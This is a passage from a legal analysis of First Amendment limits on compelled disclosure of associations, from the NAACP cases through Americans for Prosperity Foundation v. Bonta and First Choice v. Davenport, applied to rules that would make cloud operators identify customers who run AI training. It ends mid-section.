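Elsewhere in the South, officials demanded the NAACP's lists on other grounds. In 1957, Little Rock and North Little Rock, Arkansas, amended their license-tax ordinances to require any organization to state, on request, who had paid it dues or contributions, and when. Anyone could inspect the answers. The cities said some groups claiming a charitable exemption were really businesses.

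The two local NAACP branches answered every question except the one about names. The North Little Rock branch, for example, reported receipts of $252 for most of 1957. Both cities prosecuted Bates and Williams, who kept the branches' records, and the courts convicted and fined them. At trial, Bates testified that she usually renewed 150 to 200 memberships a year and had lost perhaps 100 to 150 of them since the ordinance. Williams described threats to her life and stones thrown at her home.

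The Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Bates v. Little Rock* (1960). It called the power to tax fundamental, but found "no relevant correlation" between the tax and the names. The tax depended on the kind of business an organization carried on, and neither city had ever claimed that the branches owed it. The Court noted that sources of funds might have been relevant if the branches had asked for a charitable exemption. Even when a government relies on an important power, it must therefore show how the names help it use that power in the case at hand.

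In *Shelton v. Tucker*, decided later in 1960, the information was plainly relevant. An Arkansas law required every teacher in a public school or college to list each year all the organizations they had belonged to or regularly contributed to in the previous five years. Shelton, an NAACP member who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years, refused, and the school district did not renew his contract. The Court agreed that a state may investigate whether its teachers are fit to teach, but struck down the law by five votes to four because teachers would have had to disclose a church, a political party and every social club, and many of these ties could have no bearing on the job. The majority held that a state must consider less drastic means of achieving the same purpose.

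The four dissenters thought this standard unworkable. Justice Harlan conceded that much of the information would be useless, but he did not see how officials could know in advance which memberships would matter. He would have waited for evidence that a school board had misused the lists. An agency that collects details of many cloud customers to find a few dangerous training runs could make the same argument, but *Shelton* is a reason to doubt that it would succeed.

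*Shelton* is also the most useful of these cases on confidential records. The Arkansas Supreme Court had said that school boards did not have to make the lists public, though each board could choose to. The U.S. Supreme Court found that disclosure would be a burden even if no outsider saw the lists, because teachers worked on one-year contracts and would feel constant pressure to avoid groups their school board disliked. The harm came partly from the recipients' existing power over the people who gave them the information.

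In *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a much narrower request. A committee of Florida's legislature wanted to know whether 14 alleged Communists belonged to the Miami branch of the NAACP, which had about 1,000 members. The committee did not ask for the whole membership list, but it ordered Gibson, the branch president, to bring the records and consult them while testifying. He refused, offering instead to answer from memory, and said he could connect none of the 14 with the NAACP. A state court sentenced him to six months in jail and a $1,200 fine.

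The Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state must convincingly show a "substantial relation" between the information it seeks and a compelling interest before its inquiry can intrude on association. Florida's case rested mainly on two witnesses, who said vaguely that the 14 had attended meetings or been members at some time. The Court pointed out that if the presence of Communists in the area were enough, a committee could demand the membership list of any group that Communists might want to infiltrate. The government needed a factual reason to suspect a connection between Communists and this organization.

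That principle would help a cloud customer singled out for an investigation. It is less clear how it would apply to a regulation that requires the same facts from everyone, without any accusation of wrongdoing. The campaign-finance cases are a better guide to such a regulation.

Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, a general record-keeping law could also weaken objections to a later demand for the records. Florida relied on *Uphaus v. Wyman* (1959), in which the Court had let New Hampshire obtain a summer camp's guest list. The justices distinguished *Uphaus* partly because New Hampshire already required places of accommodation to keep guest registers open to officials, which weakened the guests' claim to privacy. A cloud customer that does not challenge an identification rule when it is adopted might similarly find it harder to object when an investigator asks for its records.

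### Campaign donors and exacting scrutiny

The Court first applied these principles to a nationwide disclosure system in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Federal Election Campaign Act required political committees to record the name and address of everyone who gave more than $10. They also had to file public reports naming anyone who gave more than $100 in a year and listing the person's occupation and place of business. The challengers accepted disclosure in general but objected to the low thresholds and to the act's effect on minor parties and independent candidates.

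The government argued that the NAACP cases did not apply because the act revealed contributors rather than members. The Court rejected this distinction because a group often needs money to advocate effectively, and records of what people give and spend can reveal their beliefs as clearly as a membership list. The Court took the point about financial records from a concurring opinion in a 1974 case about bank records.

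The Court then called the required test "exacting scrutiny". It had asked for a "compelling" interest in *Bates* and *Gibson*, but now referred to a "sufficiently important" one, and its wording has varied since.

The election act's disclosure rules passed constitutional scrutiny because they showed voters who was financing a candidate, discouraged corruption by making large gifts public, and gave officials the data they needed to enforce contribution limits. Each purpose depended on knowing who the donors were, but the Alabama attorney general had no comparable use for the names of the NAACP's members.

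Minor parties asked for a general exemption because they were unlikely to win elections and their donors had more to fear. The Court agreed that the government's interest was weaker in their case, but it refused to exempt them as a class. A party would have to show a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would expose its contributors to threats, harassment or reprisals, whether from officials or private people. The Court allowed flexible proof, such as past harassment of members or the organization. A new party with no history could point to the treatment of groups with similar views.

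The challengers in *Buckley* had not met this standard. At best, they had testimony from several party officials that one or two people had declined to donate because of possible disclosure. The Court called any serious harm "highly speculative".

Six years later, the Socialist Workers Party did meet it. The party had about 60 members in Ohio and spent roughly $15,000 a year on campaigns there. Ohio required it to report the names of its contributors and everyone it paid, and kept those reports open to the public for at least six years. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court exempted the party from both requirements. The party had evidence of threatening calls, hate mail, destroyed property and shots fired at an office. In a single year, 22 members, including four in Ohio, had lost jobs because of their membership. The Federal Bureau of Investigation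 (FBI) had also watched the party for years and tried to disrupt it.

The party did not have to prove that Ohio's own disclosure law had caused any of this. The Court accepted evidence of incidents in other states, and it relied on past FBI conduct even though the government had since tried to curb such abuses.

The part of *Brown* most relevant to cloud computing concerns the people the party paid. Ohio argued that selling a party a routine service does not express support for it. The Court replied that such a business may be especially easy to frighten off, because it has no commitment to the cause and loses little by refusing the work. A small party might then be unable to hire a hall or print a leaflet. A record of purchases can therefore deserve protection even when the seller has no interest in the buyer's views.

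Only five justices joined that part of the opinion. Three others agreed to protect the contributors but did not find enough evidence that the recipients of payments faced reprisals, and Justice Blackmun would have left the question for another case. The ruling also concerned payments by a persecuted party, so it doesn't mean that every invoice for computing power is private.

*Doe v. Reed* (2010) shows how hard it is to challenge a disclosure law as a whole. More than 137,000 people in Washington State had signed a petition for a referendum on a law that gave same-sex domestic partners more rights. The state's public-records law allowed anyone to obtain the petition, and some activists planned to publish the signers' names online. The petition's sponsor and some signers sued. They claimed that it was unconstitutional to disclose any referendum petition and, separately, that it was unconstitutional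 to disclose this one.

The Supreme Court considered only the first claim. Applying exacting scrutiny, it ruled 8–1 that disclosure helped the state detect fraud and mistakes in petitions. Most petitions concern subjects such as taxes, and signing them carries little risk, so evidence about one bitter campaign could not defeat the law in general. The signers could still seek protection for their own petition, but a federal district court considered their evidence in 2011 and ruled against them.

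### How much proof of reprisal a group needs

These cases leave it unclear how much evidence of reprisals a group must produce, and whether it needs any before a court will apply exacting scrutiny. The NAACP and the Socialist Workers Party succeeded with strong evidence. The NAACP's was undisputed, and the party listed specific firings and acts of violence. In *Buckley*, evidence of one or two lost donors was not enough. Most groups that worry about disclosure probably have evidence that falls between these extremes.

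On one view, a group must prove that disclosure would likely deter association before the government has to justify requiring it. *NAACP v. Alabama* gives this view some support, because the Court found a likely restraint on association only after describing reprisals against members. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy*, a law-firm publication that argues for stronger protection, takes the opposite view. It points out that in *Buckley* the Court upheld the election act on its merits without first requiring proof of harassment. On its reading, a party needed such proof only to be exempted from a law the Court had already found justified.

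The second view is the better reading of *Buckley*, because the Court chose the test and applied it to the act in general before it examined the minor parties' evidence. It followed a similar order in *Doe*. But a challenger may gain little from this. Under exacting scrutiny, the court still weighs the government's interest against the actual burden, so a group with no evidence of a burden may get the stricter test and still lose. The Supreme Court returned to burden in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) and *First Choice v. Davenport* (2026), which both arose from state demands for donor information.

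A dissenting appeals judge in the *Buckley* litigation also pointed out that a party would need witnesses who were too frightened to donate yet willing to testify about it in public. The Supreme Court responded by relaxing the rules of proof, and it kept that approach in *Brown*. Neither decision specifies how many incidents are enough, how recent they must be or how closely another group must resemble the one suing.

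A cloud customer would face a further difficulty, because most compute rules would send its details to an operator or a federal agency rather than a public file. Evidence that neighbors or employers are hostile proves less if they are unlikely to see the report. The customer could rely on *Shelton* and argue that it fears the officials themselves. That argument would be plausible for a university laboratory that must renew its federal grants and works with a group the administration dislikes. A company that needs nothing from the government and has no unpopular supporters would find it much harder to make.

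## The exacting scrutiny test after Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the main modern authority on compelled disclosure. The Court held 6–3 that California could not require every charity raising money in the state to submit a list of its major donors in advance. The decision tightened exacting scrutiny and reduced what a challenger has to prove.

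### California's demand for donor lists

A charity that wants to raise money in California must register with the state attorney general and generally renew each year. With its renewal, it had to file a copy of its federal tax return, Form 990, including Schedule B, which lists the names and addresses of major donors and the amounts they gave. Schedule B usually covers anyone who gave more than $5,000 in the year, though for some organizations the threshold is 2% of total contributions. More than 100,000 charities had registered, and about 60,000 renewed each year.

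Two charities refused to give California the names of their donors. Americans for Prosperity Foundation promotes free markets and limited government, and Thomas More Law Center is a law firm that litigates for religious freedom and against abortion. Both had renewed their state registrations since 2001 while withholding Schedule B, the tax form that lists major donors, or blacking out the names, and for years the state did not object. In 2010 the attorney general's office began sending thousands of letters to charities that had not complied. The two groups sued after the office threatened to suspend their registrations and fine their directors and officers.

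A federal district court tried each case and ruled for the charities in 2016. Its findings about how the state used the lists weakened California's case most. State officials testified that they rarely used Schedule B in audits or investigations. The court could not find "a single, concrete instance" in which having the form before an investigation began had helped. When investigators used the information, they could have obtained it elsewhere.

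The court also found that supporters had reason to be afraid. A technology contractor at the foundation's headquarters had written online that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and slit his throat. The law center had received threats, harassing calls and obscene emails.

California promised to keep the donor lists confidential but had failed to do so. During the litigation, the foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website, including dozens the day before trial. An expert witness discovered that changing one digit in a web address opened hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents. The state then adopted a regulation forbidding disclosure. The court praised the effort but thought donors could still reasonably fear a leak.

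The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in 2018. According to Justia's summary of *Americans for Prosperity v. Becerra* (2018), the court was willing to assume that donors would face substantial harassment if their names became public. It upheld the rule anyway because the state collected the names only for its own use and the risk of an accidental leak was slight. It also held that exacting scrutiny does not require narrow tailoring, and the Supreme Court reviewed that holding.

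### The elements of the test

Exacting scrutiny after *Bonta* has five parts.

1. The government's demand must be capable of deterring association. The Court stressed that a "possible" deterrent effect is enough to bring in the test.
2. The government must have a sufficiently important interest. Preventing charity fraud easily qualified. Saving officials trouble did not.
3. There must be a substantial relation between the information and that interest. This is necessary, but since *Bonta* it is not sufficient.
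4. The demand must be narrowly tailored. Its scope has to be in reasonable proportion to the interest, and the government has to show why it needs the information from everyone when less intrusive methods exist.
5. The strength of the interest must reflect the seriousness of the actual burden on association.

California lost on the fourth part of the test. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, described a "dramatic mismatch" between fighting fraud and collecting donor lists from tens of thousands of charities, when the lists would matter in only a few cases. The state could have waited for a complaint and then sent the charity an audit letter or a subpoena. Its officials had never considered doing so, and one of them testified, "I see no reason to change what we've been doing."

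The state argued that a targeted request would warn a dishonest charity, which might then destroy evidence. The Court did not reject this argument in principle, but found that the state's own witnesses had failed to support it and that investigators routinely sent audit letters early in a case, apparently without worrying about warning anybody. Even if the risk were real in some cases, it would not have justified collecting the lists in every case. California's position was also weaker because only two other states had such a rule and California had not seriously enforced its own until 2010.

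The fourth part therefore works largely as a rule about evidence. The government needs records or testimony showing that it uses the names and that it weighed the alternatives, not just a plausible account of how names might help. California's years of practice contradicted its argument. An agency defending a new rule would have no such history, which could help or hurt its case.

### How the justices divided

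Six justices agreed that California's rule was unconstitutional, but they did not agree on the standard.

| Justices | Standard for compelled disclosure | Conclusion about California's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Exacting scrutiny, whatever the type of association | Invalid on its face |
| Alito, Gorsuch | Exacting or strict, left undecided | Invalid on its face |
| Thomas | Strict scrutiny | Invalid as applied to the two charities |
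| Sotomayor, Breyer, Kagan | Exacting scrutiny, with a fit that depends on the proven burden | Valid |

Only three justices endorsed the part of the opinion stating that exacting scrutiny governs every compelled disclosure of associations. Justice Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny, because he reads the text and history of the right to assemble as protecting anonymous association. He pointed to the Democratic-Republican societies of the 1790s, many of which met in secret. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, noted that the Court decided its leading disclosure cases before it developed modern strict scrutiny, so it could not have rejected that test in them. He saw no need to choose between the two tests because he thought California's rule failed both and the question was "not even close."

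All six justices in the majority agreed that exacting scrutiny requires narrow tailoring. A lower court that applies exacting scrutiny must therefore require it too, and no justice in the majority suggested a weaker test for a demand like California's. But no majority in *Bonta* agreed that every law requiring disclosure of supporters must meet this test. The federal government has since relied on that uncertainty to defend its own collection of donor lists.

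### Why the rule fell for every charity

Five justices held the rule invalid on its face because a substantial number of its applications were unconstitutional. The Court could instead have protected only the two charities that had proved harassment and left the rule in place for the rest.

The majority thought it unnecessary to count how many of California's charities had donors who feared disclosure, and no one had done so. The rule had the same defects each time the state applied it: the state did not use Schedule Bs to start investigations, had not considered alternatives, and had only a weak interest in convenience. Any demand for a Schedule B that might deter a donor therefore failed the test, whether the charity was a controversial think tank or a local museum, and even if some of its donors were happy to be named.

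The majority left open a different result for rules that are narrowly tailored to an important interest. A challenger who wants such a rule struck down entirely may have to show that it exposes supporters of a substantial number of groups to harassment. The Court used this distinction to reconcile *Bonta* with *Doe v. Reed*, the referendum-petition case in which it rejected a facial challenge. According to Roberts, the Court in *Reed* weighed the burden only after finding the proposed alternatives inadequate. A government that fails on tailoring therefore cannot save its rule by arguing that few people fear harassment.

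California's promise of confidentiality did not save the rule either. The Court relied on *Shelton v. Tucker*, in which teachers' disclosures to their school boards were a burden even without publication. Roberts wrote that a promise of confidentiality may reduce the burden but does not eliminate it. He added in a footnote that California's promise was not worth much, given the trial court's findings. Confidentiality therefore still counts in the government's favor, and it could count for more when a government has a better record of protecting the information than California did.

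California also pointed out that charities already gave the same form to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Court answered that each new demand for disclosure adds to the risk of deterring donors. It suggested that the federal requirement might be different because raising revenue and granting tax-exempt status "may raise issues" not presented by California's rule, which could stop a charity from operating in the state at all.

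### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that a court should first ask whether disclosure burdens anyone, and then require closer tailoring for more serious burdens. She reasoned that a rule that imposes no burden cannot impose an unnecessary one. The majority's approach would apply the same scrutiny to disclosing donors who want public recognition as to disclosing NAACP members who faced violence.

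She had a good deal of precedent for this. The Court had previously asked for evidence of likely threats, harassment or reprisals, and had held that a "subjective" chill alone does not entitle someone to sue. *Shelton* fits her account too. In that case, a member of a segregationist group testified that it planned to obtain the teachers' lists and drive out those who supported organizations it disliked. A year after passing the disclosure law, Arkansas barred public bodies from employing NAACP members. In *Reed*, by contrast, there was little evidence of reprisals, and the Court did not press Washington State on whether it could catch fraud without publishing signers' names.

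Sotomayor conceded that the two charities had proved that public exposure would endanger their donors, but argued that they had not proved that confidential reporting would. After the leaks, the attorney general's office restricted the forms to a database that only its charities section could open. It also began searching documents for donor information before posting them, and scanning public databases for copies posted by mistake. The Ninth Circuit had concluded that the remaining risk was small, and Sotomayor agreed.

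She also disputed that the lists were useless. One official had testified that she used Schedule Bs "all the time." They could help reveal a donor who was using a charity to disguise a loan, or a charity that exaggerated the value of donated goods. Investigators checked them when deciding whether to pursue a complaint. Subpoenas took time and required several layers of approval, and one official recalled charities that had fabricated or destroyed records after learning of an investigation.

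Both accounts can be true. Investigators may have opened the form whenever a complaint arrived, though no case depended on having collected it beforehand. The majority and the dissent cited the same page of testimony, which put complaints at up to about 100 a month, or at most 1,200 a year, against some 60,000 renewals. The majority concluded that the state was gathering a great many lists it would never need, while the dissent concluded that there were too many complaints for a small staff to begin each one with an audit.

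On the facial challenge, Sotomayor doubted that parents giving to an elementary school parent-teacher association, or gardeners supporting the Santa Barbara County Horticultural Society, would stop giving because a state office had their names on file. She cited a study in which anonymous gifts made up less than 1% of donations to Yale Law School, Harvard Law School and Carnegie Mellon University. In her view, groups that faced real hostility could seek exemptions. She would have been more sympathetic to a ruling that protected only the two charities.

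The strongest part of Justice Sotomayor's dissent concerns the majority's lack of direct evidence about most donors in California. The majority relied partly on the hundreds of organizations that had filed briefs supporting the challengers, from the American Civil Liberties Union to a public television station in Reno, but a brief is not evidence of what donors do. Her factual case is weaker, because an appeals court must accept a trial court's findings unless they are clearly wrong, and there was testimony on both sides. She also predicted that regulated groups would now escape their obligations by "vaguely waving" at privacy, and election law was the obvious place for that to happen.

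### Election disclosure after Bonta

SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reported on the day of the decision that the dissent raised the prospect of challenges to campaign-finance disclosure. Such challenges followed, but several important laws survived.

Later in 2021, in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos*, the First Circuit upheld a Rhode Island law on election advertising by independent groups. Groups that spent at least $1,000 a year had to report donors who gave more than $1,000, and some advertisements had to list the group's five largest donors. The court accepted that *Bonta* required narrow tailoring and found the law narrowly tailored because it covered spending close to elections, exempted small donations and let donors opt out of having their money used for election advertising. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit declined to block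 a San Francisco rule that required some political advertisements to name a committee's main donors and the main donors to those donors.

In *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023), the Tenth Circuit held that a Wyoming disclosure law was not narrowly tailored as applied to the group that challenged it. The law required the group to disclose contributions that "relate to" an election advertisement, but the group did not earmark donations for particular purposes and could not easily tell which ones counted. The state could have avoided the problem by letting donors earmark their gifts.

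These laws had a stronger case for narrow tailoring than California's did. Publishing the names directly serves the laws' purpose of informing voters, whereas California kept its lists in case an investigator wanted them. The election cases therefore offer limited help to an agency that collects names for possible later use. They do show that thresholds and opt-outs can satisfy *Bonta*, and that the general collapse of disclosure laws Sotomayor feared has not happened so far.

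### First Choice: when a group can sue

In *Bonta*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a subpoena to a single charity as a less intrusive alternative to a general demand. It considered such a subpoena five years later in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026).

In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, a religious nonprofit in the state that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. According to *Supreme Court* (2026), from the legal blog Religion Clause, the state wanted donors' names, addresses, telephone numbers and places of employment so that it could contact a sample of them and find out whether they had been misled into thinking that First Choice provided abortions. Unlike California, New Jersey was investigating one organization and had a particular use for the names.

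First Choice sued in federal court before any state court had ordered it to comply with New Jersey's subpoena. The state replied that the subpoena had not chilled anyone's association, and the Third Circuit ruled against First Choice. The dispute was about standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one.

On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that an organization in this position can challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, because the injury already exists. According to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues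 (2026), the Court reasoned that issuing the subpoena would itself deter donors. The Court said that an official demand for donor information is "enough to discourage reasonable individuals from associating with a group," as quoted in *9-0 US Supreme Court First Amendment protects pregnancy centers donor information* by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented First Choice.

Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined the ruling without really contradicting their dissent in *Bonta*. The Court asked how reasonable donors would react, which is a more objective question than whether a particular donor feels uneasy, and it relied on First Choice's allegations and sworn declarations as well as on precedent. The ruling still makes the first stage of a lawsuit considerably easier. A group can sue without producing a donor who has already been threatened, and before it must choose between surrendering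 donors' names and being held in contempt.

The Court did not decide whether New Jersey's subpoena violates the First Amendment. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes the holding as one about standing, and a group can have standing and still lose. New Jersey could still show that it has good reason to suspect deception and needs to speak to donors. The Supreme Court issued its formal judgment in June, returning the case to the Third Circuit. It is unclear whether the lower courts have since ruled on the subpoena itself.

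King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) predicts that the decision will help recipients of other investigative demands that burden speech or association. The decision is less certain to help a group when a third party, such as a cloud operator, holds its records, because the group may not learn of the demand in time to sue.

Nonprofits have continued to fight subpoenas from state attorneys general. In October 2026 a court blocked one that West Virginia's attorney general had sent to environmental groups, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). In November the attorney general withdrew a subpoena to the education fund of a citizen action group, which had complained that the investigation threatened free speech, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena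 of advocacy group's education fund* (2026). The withdrawal spared the group from complying but set no precedent.

### Donor reports to the IRS

The most important pending test of *Bonta* concerns the IRS, the original recipient of Schedule B. Federal law requires charities to report their major donors to the IRS to keep tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In 2020 the IRS stopped asking most other kinds of nonprofits for donors' names, as the Institute for Free Speech's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) notes. The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian research group in Ohio, sued to end the requirement for charities too.

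A federal district court in Ohio held that exacting scrutiny applies, according to *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service* by FIRE, which has filed a brief supporting Buckeye. The IRS argued for a much looser test of "reasonableness." The court refused to give either side judgment without a trial and sent the question of the standard to the Sixth Circuit for an early appeal, according to another supporting brief (Shapiro and Burrus 2025).

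The government's case depends on a difference that Roberts mentioned in *Bonta*. A charity that refused California's demand could lose the right to raise money in the state, whereas one that refuses the IRS risks losing a tax benefit. On this view, nobody has to accept a tax exemption, and a charity that wants one can fairly be asked for information connected with it. In March 2026, the IRS again urged the Sixth Circuit not to apply heightened review, according to Law360's *The Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service et al*.

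In a brief for Buckeye, the Institute for Free Speech (2025) argues that no general rule lowers scrutiny for conditions on voluntary tax benefits, and warns that the government's theory would carve "a gaping hole in the Constitution." The worry has some force, because governments attach conditions to many benefits, and a legislature could often avoid *Bonta* if all it had to do was call something a benefit. Yet Roberts raised the distinction himself, and the Court probably would not have mentioned it if tax reporting were obviously the same as California's rule.

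If exacting scrutiny applies, much will depend on whether the IRS uses donors' names. A lawyer quoted by Loeb & Loeb (2026) calls this the central issue carried over from *Bonta*, because the demand for donor lists is not narrowly tailored if the agency does not really use them to enforce tax law. The agency's record of protecting confidential information may also matter. A brief from the Iowa Attorney General (2025), on behalf of several states, cites the district court's statement that the IRS acknowledges at least 14 unauthorized disclosures of Form 990 information since 2010. That is far fewer than the nearly 2,000 forms that California exposed.

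The Sixth Circuit heard argument on April 29, 2026, the day the Supreme Court decided *First Choice*. Bloomberg Government's *Discovery in Donor Disclosure Case Splits Appeals Panel* (2026) reported that the judges disagreed about whether the parties needed to gather more evidence, and that Judge Chad Readler was skeptical of the looser standard. On May 11 the Buckeye Institute (2026) wrote to the Sixth Circuit that *First Choice* had settled the matter, quoting the statement that a demand for donor information "must overcome heightened First Amendment scrutiny."

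That sentence helps Buckeye, and all nine justices joined the opinion containing it. But the case was about standing, so the government can argue that the Court did not need to settle the standard for every demand. "Heightened" is also a broader term than "exacting" and does not by itself require the kind of tailoring that California failed to show.

The appeal was still undecided in July 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. If the IRS wins because tax exemption is voluntary, the decision would have little bearing on rules that apply to people who receive no government benefit. If Buckeye wins on the standard of scrutiny, the case would continue, because the district court has yet to make findings about how the IRS uses Schedule B, and findings of that kind decided *Bonta*.

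## Whether renting computing power is an act of association

A cloud customer who wants the protection of exacting scrutiny must first identify an association that the operator's records would reveal.

The records could involve three kinds of relationship: between the customer and the cloud operator, among people inside the customer organization, such as staff or volunteers, and between the customer and any outside supporters who give it money or help with a project. A customer could have no right to hide that it rents from Amazon and still have a strong claim to keep its supporters' names private.

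### The Jaycees and the skating rink

*Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984) is the leading Supreme Court case on what counts as association. The Jaycees, or Junior Chamber of Commerce, trained young men in business and civic leadership. Women could join only as associate members, who could not vote or hold office. When Minnesota chapters admitted women as full members, the national organization tried to expel those chapters. Minnesota applied its antidiscrimination law, and the Jaycees argued that the law violated their members' freedom of association.

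The Court distinguished two freedoms. The first, freedom of intimate association, protects close personal relationships, above all within families, that are small, selective and secluded from outsiders. The Minneapolis chapter had about 430 members and the St. Paul chapter about 400, and both admitted almost any man of the right age, so they did not qualify. Almost no cloud customer would qualify either, though a couple with a private website might.

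Freedom of expressive association protects people who join together to speak, worship, petition the government or pursue a wide range of political, educational, religious and cultural aims. The Jaycees had this freedom because they lobbied, raised funds and took public positions. They lost because Minnesota had a compelling interest in ending discrimination, and the Jaycees had no evidence that women members would stop them from expressing their views. The Court said that a government can infringe the freedom by, among other things, forcing people to disclose that they belong to a group that seeks anonymity.

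Justice O'Connor (1984), concurring in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees*, reached the same result for different reasons. She thought commercial associations deserve only minimal protection, and that nobody has a constitutional right to choose employees, customers or suppliers free of regulation. In her view, a group is commercial unless its activities are "predominantly" protected expression. The Jaycees easily counted as commercial because they called their members customers and their national officers spent more than 80% of their time on recruitment.

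An AI company that sells a chatbot and also publishes research could say that expression makes up a substantial part of its work, which might be enough under the majority opinion but not under O'Connor's. No other justice joined her opinion, and in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000) the Court held that a group need not exist to spread a message, as long as it engages in expression that the law could impair. A court today would therefore probably not require expression to be the company's main activity.

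Protected association would require more than a crowd. In 1985 Dallas created a license for teenage dance halls and limited admission to people aged 14 to 18. The owner of the Twilight Skating Rink divided his floor with plastic cones, so that teenagers danced on one side while people of all ages skated to the same music on the other. He argued that the age limit violated the teenagers' right to associate with older people, but the Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989).

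The rink had as many as 1,000 customers a night. Most were strangers, anyone could pay to enter, and nothing suggested that the dancers took positions on public questions. The Court called them "patrons of the same business establishment". It accepted that almost everything people do contains "some kernel of expression", including walking down the street, but held that this is not enough for First Amendment protection. It then upheld the age limit, requiring only a rational basis for it.

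The two decisions help show which relations count as association, but they don't settle how much information the government may demand about a protected relation, because neither case was about disclosure. Minnesota did not ask for the Jaycees' membership list, and Dallas did not ask for the dancers' names.

### Applying the cases to a cloud account

A customer relates to a cloud operator much as the dancers related to the rink. The operator's customers are strangers who happen to use machines in the same building, and it accepts nearly anyone who pays. The exception is an operator that donates computing power because it supports what the customer is doing. Its file on that customer's account is also a record of the donation.

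The ties among people in an organization depend on the kind of organization. In *Jaycees*, the Supreme Court said that the state may regulate the choice of fellow employees much more freely than the choice of a spouse. A list of the engineers who logged in to a company's account shows who works there, but a list of the volunteers who logged in to a protest campaign's account shows who belongs to the campaign.

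A customer's best argument rests on its relationship with its supporters, because the Supreme Court has treated financial contributions as a form of association since *Buckley v. Valeo*. A payment card in a supporter's name, or a collaborator's home address in the access log, could identify someone with no public connection to the group.

Operators who want to sue on behalf of their customers could also cite *Stanglin*. The rink's owner was asserting his patrons' rights, and a Texas appeals court had allowed it. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote that nobody had raised the issue before it, which is far from approval.

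### Whether an account is only commerce

A court could reasonably start by treating an operator's file on an ordinary customer as a sales record. The operator asks everyone the same questions, regardless of their beliefs, and most of the answers describe businesses. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, Mark and Scher (2025) treat hardware as outside the First Amendment, although they expect the amendment to protect academic AI research.

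A court would also worry about the consequences of treating a purchase as expressive association whenever the buyer has a cause. Advocacy groups buy electricity, insurance and telephone service from suppliers who know who they are. Under that rule, the government might have to satisfy exacting scrutiny to make a telephone company keep billing records. The Court held in *Stanglin* that a kernel of expression in an activity is not enough to bring it under First Amendment protection.

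This argument is convincing about the purchase but much less so about the people whom the record identifies. Suppose Dallas had ordered the rink's owner to report everyone who attended a political meeting there. Renting the floor would still have been commerce, but the list of names would have revealed an association. O'Connor would have let states regulate business freely, yet she placed demands for membership lists among the rules that courts must examine carefully. She wrote that even the most expressive group collects dues, buys printing materials, rents lecture halls and serves coffee and cakes, and she did not think these activities made it a business.

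The rule treats everyone alike, but that does not help the government much either. Alabama's registration law and Little Rock's license tax applied to many kinds of organizations, but officials still used them to demand the names of NAACP members.

The reply, however, protects people only as far as the file connects them with the group. If the file contains a group's registered name, office address and corporate card number, the government learns only that the group rents servers, as most organizations with a website do. A court would probably regard that as commerce, even if the group were very unpopular. Every Schedule B that California demanded in *Bonta* was a list of donors, but most cloud files would not name any supporters. A group is therefore likely to do better if it challenges a rule's use against itself, with evidence of what its own file would reveal.

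### Four kinds of customer

The names in an operator's file depend partly on who pays for the account and who uses it.

| Customer | Who usually pays | People the file would probably identify |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI laboratory | The company | Executives, large investors and employees |
| University consortium | The universities, or a research grant | Lead researchers, and students and partners who log in |
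| Advocacy or religious group | The group, from donations | Directors, staff and volunteers who log in, and occasionally a donor |
| Volunteer collective | One member or a sponsor | Whoever opened the account, and members who log in |

A commercial laboratory has the weakest claim. O'Connor compared the Jaycees with a large law firm that had recently lost a discrimination case. She wrote that the firm could not have escaped the law even by showing that it engaged in substantial protected activity. An AI company that publishes papers and lobbies Congress is in much the same position. It may have good reason to hide the size of its next training run from competitors, but that reason is to protect a trade secret and has little to do with association. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects commercial AI research too, though perhaps less strongly than academic research. But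 protecting a company's papers would not make its chip rental an expressive association, and whether training a model is itself speech is a separate question.

A university consortium has a stronger claim, because education is among the ends that the Court listed in *Jaycees* and researchers join such projects to publish. But academics usually want people to know whom they work with, and their papers name authors and funders, so an operator's file would often reveal nothing new. It could reveal a collaboration before publication, or show that a scientist at a federal agency was quietly helping with a study that the agency's leaders disliked. A state university is also part of a state government and may have trouble asserting First Amendment rights of its own, so the individual researchers would be safer plaintiffs.

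An immigrants' rights group that trained a model on asylum decisions would count as an expressive association under either opinion in *Jaycees*. Training its own model would not make the group commercial any more than printing its own leaflets would. If it began selling access to law firms, O'Connor would have asked whether sales had become its main activity, since in her view an association "must choose its market". The group's main difficulty would be proving that the file also identified volunteers, donors or the people it helps, since its directors and senior staff are probably on its website already.

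A collective whose members use pseudonyms may have the most to lose, but the precedents fit it least well.

Example: A group without a legal name

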